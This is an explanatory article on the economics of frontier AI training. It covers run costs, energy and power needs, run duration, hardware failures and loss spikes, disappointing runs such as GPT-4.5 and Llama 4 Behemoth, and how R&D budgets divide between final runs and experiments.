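The largest run with a detailed public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. That is about 12 times GPT-4's amortised cost, and more than the roughly $310 million it would have been if costs had grown 2.4 times a year.

Epoch AI calculated the cost of Grok 4 in two ways, and both gave $490 million. One multiplied the GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.90–2.20 per hour, and the other added the hardware's depreciation to the cost of electricity. The earlier finding that rental prices give twice the amortised cost therefore does not always hold. The ratio depends on the rental market, and the price used for Grok 4, about $2 per H100-hour, is far below the $5.50 implied for Llama.

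The number of GPU-hours is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred it from what was known about Grok 3 and from xAI's often vague statements about how much it had increased training. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that much computation in 246 million GPU-hours, the H100s would have to average 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, well above the 35% that Meta and DeepSeek reached. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. At 35% of the 16-bit peak, the run would have taken about 400 million GPU-hours and cost about $800 million. The estimate also covers all of Grok 4's training, so pre-training alone cost less.

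Public information about 2026 is more limited. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database of models. As of July 2026, the record was about $400 million in 2023 dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. Developers disclose so little about their newest models that there have probably been more expensive runs whose cost outsiders can't estimate.

Extrapolating from earlier models gives a rough estimate of the present cost. If the cost grows 2.4 times a year from GPT-4, a record run in December 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion. If it grows 3.5 times a year from Grok 4, the run would cost $2.9 billion. Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, has put the cost of a leading model higher, at $3–5 billion, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. He gave no breakdown, so the amount may include experiments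 and staff as well as the final run.

A new model can cost less to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's. The trend in record costs therefore describes the largest runs, and a typical new release may cost much less.

### How much energy a run uses

The energy calculation also starts from GPU-hours. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so the chips used for Llama 3.1 405B could have consumed up to

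30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 21.6 million kilowatt-hours

or 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh). This covers the chips alone. The site also has to power ordinary processors, network switches, cooling and the equipment that converts the electricity to the right voltage.

For Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied the chips' power by 2.03 to include the other computing equipment, by 1.2 to include cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because the average draw during training is about three-quarters of the maximum. Together, these factors raise the chips-only figure by 83%. The table applies the same factors to four runs, using the illustrative GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and assuming 700-watt chips for all four.

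| Run | GPU-hours | Chips alone, at full power | Whole site, at average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 2.0 GWh | 3.6 GWh |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8 million | 5.4 GWh | 10 GWh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | 21.6 GWh | 39 GWh |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | 172 GWh | 310 GWh |

Only the last row uses factors that Epoch AI chose for the specific site, and a more efficient site would use less energy. The overhead is still in line with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which assumes that an AI data centre needs about 2.5 times the rated power of its chips. The corresponding factor for Grok 4 is 2.4 before the adjustment for average draw.

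The 310 GWh for training Grok 4 equals the yearly energy use of a town of about 4,000 Americans, as Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. That comparison counts all their energy use, including fuel for transport and industry, so 310 GWh would cover the household electricity of many more people.

Estimates of the resulting emissions vary more. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's emissions at about 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide, assuming natural gas supplied all the electricity. Stanford HAI's estimate is less than half that, at 72,816 tons.

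### Why electricity is a small part of the bill

By the same factors, an H100 and its share of the site use about 1.3 kilowatt-hours in an hour of training. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 13 cents, while renting the chip for the hour costs about $2. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of the run by only 6–7%.

For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed an electricity price between 8 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the 310 GWh would cost between $25 million and $62 million, or 5–13% of the $490 million total. Cottier and colleagues' average of 9% for earlier models falls within this range.

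The upfront cost of a data centre is also far higher than its yearly operating cost. A data centre with a capacity of one gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 megawatts (MW), typically requires $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Four years of operation would cost less than a tenth of the initial investment. Once the data centre is built, its owner loses more by leaving the chips idle than by paying a high price for electricity.

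### Why available power can still limit a run

A developer may be able to afford the electricity for a run but have no site that can deliver it fast enough. Energy is the total electricity the run consumes, while power is the rate at which the site has to supply it. Finishing a run sooner takes about the same energy but more power, because more chips have to work at once.

To complete Grok 4's 246 million GPU-hours in 100 days, a developer would need about 102,500 H100s running continuously. With the overheads above, the site would have to supply up to 175 MW. To finish in 30 days, the developer would need about 342,000 chips and 580 MW. The electricity bill would be nearly the same, but the 30-day run would need a site more than three times as large.

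A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, Epoch AI estimates, so money alone cannot provide one quickly. Ostrovsky says that a shortage of grid connections has held up AI companies, which have responded by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. xAI used this method to get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW, but training a leading model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

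The power needed to train large models has grown quickly. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra needed 35 MW. Stanford HAI reports that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth each drew more than 100 MW during training. It adds that figures for many newer models are unavailable because their developers disclose too little.

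The largest sites now have far more capacity than this. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the following estimates for November 2026. They cover the computing equipment but not cooling, which typically adds 20–40% at peak.

| Site | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

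For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates describe the power a whole site can draw, which may be much more than any one run uses, since an owner can divide a site among several jobs and customers.

These sites could repeat the largest known runs quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked on one run as efficiently as Grok 4's cluster did, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week. Developers are more likely to use the extra capacity for larger runs, experiments or inference.

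How much power future runs need depends on how fast computation grows relative to the efficiency of the chips and the length of the runs:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing by a factor of 4–5 a year. The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year, and runs may become 10–20% longer each year. At the midpoints of these ranges, power grows by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, a year. Historically it has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.2 a year, partly because the length of runs used to grow faster. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest run of 2030 will draw 4–16 GW, allowing for annual power growth by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9.

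The forecast does not model in detail whether utilities and power plants could supply that much. Planned construction looks sufficient for the next couple of years. Starting from 100 MW in 2025, the same growth rates give roughly 1–2.4 GW in 2028, and Microsoft plans to have 2.3 GW for computing equipment at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin that year. The upper half of the 2030 range would need much larger sites or a way to train one model at several sites at once.

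Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one data centre campus, according to Epoch AI. A report listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes how a developer could spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The report forecasts that developers will build sites of several gigawatts first.

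## Why does a run take months, and what happens when it fails?

The length of a run depends on its total computation and on how fast the chips get through it:

days = C / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Spread over that many chips, its 30.84 million GPU-hours come to 78 days. If each chip kept working at the same speed, a million H100s could do the job in 31 hours. No developer could get close to this, however much it spent, because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for one another.

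### Why more chips bring diminishing returns

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 1.2 million steps. Most used batches of 16 million tokens, and a step of that size took about six seconds on 16,384 chips. The chips can divide the work within a step, but the steps have to happen in order. To finish sooner, a developer can take fewer steps with larger batches, or divide each batch among more chips.

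Larger batches help only up to a point. A batch is a sample of the training text, so the direction it gives for adjusting the parameters is partly random. A larger sample averages out more of the randomness. Once the direction is nearly right, more text hardly improves it, and the optimizer still can't move much further in one step because the best direction changes along the way. Kaplan and colleagues describe the trade-off with two formulas:

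steps = S × (1 + B\*/B)

tokens = D × (1 + B/B\*)

S is the smallest number of steps needed to reach a given loss, which requires very large batches. D is the smallest number of tokens needed to reach the same loss, which requires very small batches. B is the batch size, and B\* is the critical batch size, at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

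| Batch size | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 × S | 1.1 × D |
| The critical size | 2 × S | 2 × D |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1 × S | 11 × D |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of steps by 45% but multiplies the tokens, and therefore the computation, by 5.5.

The critical batch size grows as the loss falls, which is one reason to enlarge the batches during training. Kaplan and colleagues' fit gives a critical size of about 7 million tokens at a loss of 2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches were about 13 times that size, so the fit probably doesn't hold for newer models and optimizers. But training still takes at least S steps at any batch size.

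When the same batch is divided among more chips, they spend a larger share of their time communicating. Llama was trained using many copies of the model, each spread across 128 chips and processing its own part of the batch. At every step the copies had to combine their results so that they all made the same update. Meta measured 43% utilisation with 8,192 chips. With 16,384 chips and the same batch, each copy had half as much text to process between exchanges, and utilisation fell to 41%. Doubling the chips made training about 1.86 times as fast.

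That is still a good return, but it gets worse as each copy's share of the batch shrinks. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) give 30% as a rule of thumb for utilisation in training on NVIDIA chips, and attribute the shortfall to communication, waiting for memory and power limits. Even in tests designed to maximise speed, chips of the H100's generation reached only about 80% of their advertised peak, because they can't draw enough power to sustain it.

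### How long should a run last?

Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 large language models and found that the training time of leading models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This growth probably has a limit. If a run goes on too long, a rival can start later with better chips and methods, spend the same amount, and finish at the same time with a better model. Epoch AI uses this argument to estimate the longest run that makes economic sense.

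Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r per year. Delaying the start by a day makes the whole run slightly more productive, by r/365. It also removes one day of training, which matters more when the run is short. The gain and the loss are equal when

best run length = 1/r

Epoch AI estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance as the year before, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. The combined improvement is a factor of 4.05 a year, so r is ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best length for a run is 1/r, which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

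The table shows the formula's results for a developer with a deadline two years away. One unit of useful work is what the developer could do in one year with today's chips and methods.

| Length of run | Start | Productivity at the start | Useful work by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Now | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | Month 12 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 8.6 months | Month 15.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 6 months | Month 18 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
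| 3 months | Month 21 | 11.6 | 2.9 |

The two-year run does less than half as much useful work as the best one. Near the best length, the exact choice matters little, since a run of six months or a year does only 5–6% less than the best.

The estimate of the longest sensible run depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI puts at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. The 90% interval is therefore wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months. In an earlier version of the calculation, Epoch AI assumed slower progress and got about 15 months.

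The argument also assumes that progress is smooth, that developers buy their chips and that they can't adopt new methods during a run. The last assumption is only partly true, because a developer can change the data or the learning rate midway, although a new architecture usually means starting again. A developer that rents chips has more reason to wait and then use many of them briefly. A developer with a growing budget also has more reason to wait if it can't add chips during a run. With spending growing 3.5-fold a year, the same formula would give about 4.5 months. Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of its main estimate because it thinks developers can add chips partway through, with some engineering work.

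If the current trend continues, leading runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in about May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes runs of two to nine months, which is consistent with the 8.6-month limit.

### How often the hardware fails

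A run that uses thousands of chips for months is interrupted many times. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the settings. The other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours on average. Meta traced about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and faults in the GPUs and their memory were the largest group.

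The individual chips were quite reliable. The 54 days amount to 21.2 million GPU-hours, or about 50,700 per unexpected interruption. At that rate, one GPU would run for nearly six years between failures. But the chips work on every step together, and in a run of this kind a single failure stops all of them.

After a failure, the training program replaces the broken machine, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Saving checkpoints often means repeating less work, but the saving itself takes time. If checkpoints grow in proportion to the number of parameters, one for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 20 times as large as the one for Argonne's 20-billion-parameter model, or 4.7 terabytes. The share of time lost is roughly

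w/τ + (τ/2 + r)/M

where τ is the time between checkpoints, w is how long training pauses to save one, r is the time needed to find the fault and restart, and M is the average time between failures. The τ/2 is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints.

The next table uses Llama's M of 186 minutes. Meta did not publish the other values, so the half-minute pause for each checkpoint and the five minutes for each restart are assumptions.

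| Time between checkpoints | Lost to saving | Lost to failures | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.8% | 18.9% | 19.7% |
| 30 minutes | 1.7% | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| 15 minutes | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| 5 minutes | 10.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% |

The best interval between checkpoints is √(2wM), here about 14 minutes, with a loss of 10%. Over the 54 days, that loss comes to 2.1 million GPU-hours, worth about $4 million at $2 an hour. Hourly checkpoints would nearly double it. Meta reports that more than 90% of the time went into useful training, so its actual loss must have been slightly lower than the 10% estimated here. Automation helped a lot, so the failures required major manual work only three times.

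Larger clusters fail more often. If 100,000 chips were as reliable as Meta's, something would fail every half hour. With the same pauses and restart times, the run would lose about a third of its time even at the best checkpoint interval. Developers at that scale need much faster restarts or software that can continue without the broken machine. In the web page *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, is quoted as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with GPT-4's software. The model needed more chips than one cluster could supply. He expected another tenfold increase to require better fault tolerance.

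Meta trained OPT-175B, a model of about GPT-3's size, on 992 GPUs in late 2021 and published the team's logbook. The team expected training to take about 33 days without problems, but it took about two months. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and that the team took more than 100 machines out of service over the course of the run. The cluster used only 124 machines at a time. Automation came later.

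Faults that do not stop the run are more dangerous. Chips and software can both return wrong numbers without an error message. During the training of GPT-4.5, a rare bug in torch.sum, a function for adding numbers, silently produced wrong results, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. OpenAI's engineers took a long time to find it. Restarting from a checkpoint does not fix such a fault if the error has already affected the saved parameters.

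### When the loss spikes

Training can also go wrong while all the machines work correctly. In a loss spike, the loss suddenly jumps. Sometimes it comes back down by itself, and sometimes the model never recovers.

*PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang et al., 2022) reports about 20 loss spikes during the training of a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The spikes came at irregular intervals, sometimes late in the run, and the team did not see them in its smaller models. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, and the loss did not spike again at the same point.

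The team trained on the same batches again from a different checkpoint and saw no spike, so bad text alone was not the cause. The spike came from the combination of a particular batch and a particular state of the parameters, and cleaning the data would not have prevented it. When the loss diverged, the OPT-175B team used a different remedy, returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate.

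Rollbacks worked less well for DeepSeek-V4. They restored the model to a healthy state, but new spikes followed because the cause remained. DeepSeek found that the spikes always came with outliers, or extremely large values, in the mixture-of-experts layers. Routing, the choice of which experts process each token, seemed to make the outliers worse. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two remedies.

One is anticipatory routing, in which slightly older parameters choose the experts and the current ones do the rest of the calculation. Normally, the same version of the parameters does both, so a bad update affects both at once. To avoid keeping two versions of the model in memory, the program fetches each batch several steps early, chooses the experts with the parameters it has at that moment, and stores those choices until they are needed.

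Anticipatory routing makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek used it only when necessary. When the program detected a spike, it went back a short way, switched the method on for a while, and then returned to normal training. DeepSeek calls the total overhead negligible. For example, if the method were active for 5,000 of the run's roughly 350,000 steps, it would add about 0.3% to the training time.

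The other remedy, clamping, limits the outliers directly. Each expert multiplies pairs of numbers, one from a "linear" part and one from a "gate" part, and the product is enormous if both are very large. Throughout the training of both V4 models, DeepSeek kept the linear part between −10 and 10 and the gate part at or below 10, so no product could exceed 100 in size. It found no harm to the models' performance.

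The report doesn't separate the effects of the two methods, and DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why they work. The main evidence that they work is that two very large runs finished. Another developer with a different architecture couldn't be sure of the same result.

### Runs that finish but disappoint

A run can also finish without technical problems and produce a model that is not worth its cost. The best-known possible examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

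OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The training run succeeded technically, but the model was a poor product. OpenAI's researchers said in a public discussion that it had met their goal of a tenfold advance over GPT-4. CEO Sam Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" because it was not a reasoning model, as *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times its price for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its service for software developers within five months.

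Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training. It had 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Meta said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several mathematics and science tests and that it had used Behemoth to help train a smaller model, Llama 4 Maverick. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results, and was discussing whether to abandon it.

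If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 4's data mixture, 6ND gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed Meta reported for its 32,000 chips, this would take about seven weeks and 37 million GPU-hours, or $74 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed Behemoth's result partly on Meta's decision to change the routing method mid-run. Meta has not confirmed this diagnosis.

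### Did OpenAI fail at pre-training for two years?

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis made a stronger claim about OpenAI in November 2025. They wrote that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the last new leading model that OpenAI had both pre-trained successfully at full scale and "broadly deployed". The claim is limited to broadly deployed models, so it is consistent with OpenAI having completed and released GPT-4.5. The article, which argues for the strength of Google's chips, gives no evidence for the claim.

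SemiAnalysis also says that the reasoning models o1 and o3, and then GPT-5, were built on base models from the GPT-4o era. OpenAI has never confirmed this, as the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 notes in *刚刚，OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* (2026).

Palazzolo writes in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* that OpenAI had recently struggled with pre-training. Before the release of GPT-5, employees found that some changes to pre-training helped smaller models but stopped working as the model grew, according to Longport's *Ultraman internal letter exposed*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was developing a model code-named Shallotpeat to fix bugs that had arisen in pre-training. These accounts are specific and consistent, but they are not independent, because they all trace back to The Information and its unnamed sources.

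Another explanation for the gap is that OpenAI may have had better uses for its chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that post-training offered a better return at the time, and that combining it with a base model as large as GPT-4.5's would have taken too much time and compute. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step up in the GPT series, would have occupied about half of them for three months. He told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible". Three months may be too low, because 250,000 H100s running at 35% of their 16-bit peak would need about four and a half months.

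The gap ended with a base model code-named Spud, which OpenAI released as GPT-5.5. Its pre-training finished on 24 March 2026, according to *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud* (Law, 2026). Altman reportedly told employees that the company would close its video app, Sora, partly to free computing capacity for the new model (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*). Brockman, quoted on the podcast CoRecursive, said that Spud brought together "maybe two years' worth of research", though this doesn't mean that runs had failed for two years. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis told its clients that OpenAI had overcome its pre-training problems and was working on a much larger model, Doug, according to *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026).

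OpenAI's published losses provide limited evidence. thezvi points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them 14 months apart. OpenAI could therefore already train a base model of that quality by early 2025, but it seems to have lacked one that was cheap enough to serve widely. Most likely, some attempts to scale up did fail, and the shortage of chips and the success of reasoning models made it less urgent to try again. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI abandoned any full runs, or how many.

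### What a late failure costs

A failure costs more the later the developer discovers it. Hugging Face found the bug in SmolLM3 after 1 trillion of 11 trillion tokens and could afford to start again. If a similar fault had affected every checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta had found it after 80% of the run, the company would have lost 24.7 million GPU-hours, worth about $49 million at $2 an hour.

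The developer would also lose time. The first 80% of the run took the equivalent of 63 days on the full cluster, so the model would be at least 63 days late, plus the time engineers need to find the cause. Buying more chips wouldn't easily make up the delay, because a run's speed increases less than in proportion to the number of chips. Meanwhile, other developers would benefit from progress in chips and methods. At the rates of progress Epoch AI estimates, a run that starts 63 days later gets about 27% more out of the same budget.

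A developer can sometimes recover part of a run's value, as Meta did by using Behemoth to help train a smaller model. But the chips cannot be used for anything else during the run. With 24.7 million GPU-hours, a developer could have repeated the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 nine times, or run Hugging Face's standard ablation about 85,000 times.

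## How many full runs can a developer afford?

A developer's computing budget for research and development (R&D) has to pay for full runs and for all the work that leads up to them. The number of full runs it can afford in a year is

full runs = R&D compute × share for full runs / cost of one run

where R&D compute is the year's spending in dollars.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented example at a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, with about a tenth of it going to the final runs behind its released models. GPT-4.5 was by far the largest of these. Epoch AI assumes that its training took 40,000–100,000 H100s, lasted 90–165 days and cost $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $400 million, so the formula becomes

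$5 billion × 0.10 / $400 million = 1.25

OpenAI could therefore afford one run of GPT-4.5's size, with about $100 million left over for smaller ones. Training GPT-4o, for example, probably cost about $36 million, assuming it took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the middle of Epoch AI's range) and the chips ran at 35% utilisation.

OpenAI's whole $5 billion could have paid for 12.5 runs like GPT-4.5, at $400 million each. The 90% it spent on other things could have paid for about 11,000 experiments at a thousandth of that scale, at $400,000 each.

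These numbers are approximate. If the three inputs for GPT-4.5 vary independently, there is about an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million, in which case the whole budget would pay for 7 to 25 runs. Epoch AI uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training in its article on GPT-5.

The $5 billion is also uncertain because it comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when spending for the last quarter was still a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion. With four years it would be $4 billion, and the final runs' share of the total would drop from about 10% to 7%.

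### What share goes to final runs?

Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by studying two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost.

Companies pay for training months before they release a model. Denain and Wu therefore compared each company's spending over a year with the cost of training the models it released in the year starting one quarter later. They took most of the training compute figures from Epoch AI's database and converted them to dollars using assumed ranges for utilisation and rental prices. When a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing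 random values from those ranges each time.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The estimates are very uncertain, especially for MiniMax. Much of its estimated training cost comes from Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes the experiments for Hailuo.

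The study also gives inconsistent figures for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5–20% in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix, and a lower utilisation makes the final runs more expensive. Z.ai's total covers only computing that it bought from other companies, so its full R&D spending was higher and the true share was lower. The result for Z.ai may also depend heavily on which months are counted. Epoch AI puts Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would be 85% of the year's total.

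The main finding still looks sound for OpenAI and Z.ai. Final runs would have to cost about five times the estimate at OpenAI and four times at Z.ai to make up half of R&D compute. At MiniMax, slightly more than twice the estimate would be enough.

The shares measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail, engineers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between runs. Suppose final runs account for 10% of spending and reach 35% utilisation, while everything else averages 15%. Final runs would then account for about 21% of the FLOP.

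Companies behind the leaders may spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from others which ideas work, but three companies are too few to tell. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

### What does the rest of the compute do?

Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, basic research and the training of models that the company never releases. How much goes to each is unknown. OpenAI's accounts don't clearly separate "training" from "research", so Epoch AI combined the two.

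The study treats a run as final only if it led to a released model, so an abandoned full run would be part of the other 90%. OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion could have included several such runs. The 1.25 runs in the example above are therefore an estimate of successful runs, and the company may have attempted more.

Large experiments can use up a budget quickly. A test at a tenth of GPT-4.5's scale would cost $40 million, so ten of them would cost as much as the full run. Figures in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* on the development of Tülu 3, a set of post-trained models from the nonprofit institute Ai2, suggest the same is true in post-training. About 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and took 8 or 32 GPUs less than a day. About 19% used a 70-billion-parameter model and took 32 or 64 GPUs two to three days. At the middle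 of these ranges, the 70-billion-parameter experiments used more GPU time in total than the 8-billion-parameter ones. A handful of experiments on a 405-billion-parameter model used 256 GPUs each for several days.

### Are full runs really scarce?

The largest data centers can do a growing number of training runs of a fixed size. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original run took. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double these numbers by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin to reach over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

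The same calculation gives very different results for larger runs. Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, or 1.1 billion GPU-hours a month. The table assumes that the whole site works as efficiently as the original clusters did.

| Run | GPU-hours | Runs per month at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | 2.7 million | 410 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | 36 |
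| Grok 4 | 246 million | 4.5 |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 2.46 billion | 0.45 |

The owner could train a new Llama 3.1 405B more than once a day, but would have little reason to, because the model would be far behind current ones. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would occupy the site for more than two months, and probably longer because utilisation would fall.

Developers still do few full runs at the largest scale because they use most of their additional compute to make the runs bigger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many. If the cost of a full run grows as fast as the R&D budget, and the share of the budget spent on full runs stays the same, a developer can afford the same number of runs as before.

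OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of this goes to R&D, as in 2025, and a tenth of the R&D share goes to final training runs, OpenAI will have $2.5 billion for them. If costs follow their past trend, a record run at the end of 2026 will cost between $1.1 billion and $2.9 billion. OpenAI could therefore afford one or two such runs, about as many as in 2024, even though its R&D budget would be five times as large.

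Anthropic's position is similar. About 60% of its compute spending in 2025 went to R&D, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its total computing and infrastructure bill at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. If R&D still received 60% of that and final runs received a tenth of the R&D share, Anthropic would have about $2.4 billion a year for final runs. Both calculations take the one-tenth share from OpenAI's 2024 spending, and doubling that share would double the number of runs.

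Developers don't always make their runs as large as they can. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, even though the companies' stocks of chips grew much faster. So a developer could have done more runs of the size it was using.

### Why choose one large run over several smaller ones?

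A developer gets little benefit from having several similar models, because most users want the best one. Dividing the budget makes each model worse. In the scaling formula as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, the reducible loss of a model with the best split between size and text is proportional to

C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.178)

where C is the training compute. The next table shows what happens when a developer divides a fixed budget equally.

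| Number of runs | Reducible loss of each, compared with a single run | Compute efficiency gain needed to match the single run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% higher | 2 times |
| 4 | 28% higher | 4 times |
| 10 | 51% higher | 10 times |

A developer could train four copies of one design, each on a quarter of the budget, and keep the best. To match a single run that used the whole budget, the best copy would need a reducible loss 22% lower than expected, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

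Trying four different designs makes more sense, but one would have to be four times as efficient as the design the developer would otherwise have used. Developers can search for such improvements with proxy runs at a tiny fraction of the price. As long as the results carry over to the full size, many small experiments followed by one large run are better than a few medium-sized runs.

A developer could also do the runs one after another and use what it learned from the first in the second. If the two runs split the compute budget equally, those lessons would have to double compute efficiency for the second model to match a single run with the whole budget. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress triples compute efficiency each year, which amounts to a gain of about 32% in three months. If a developer replaced a six-month run with two three-month runs on the same chips, the second would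 therefore have only about two-thirds of the effective compute of the six-month run. Efficiency would double if the second run started 7.6 months after the first, so splitting makes more sense for very long runs.

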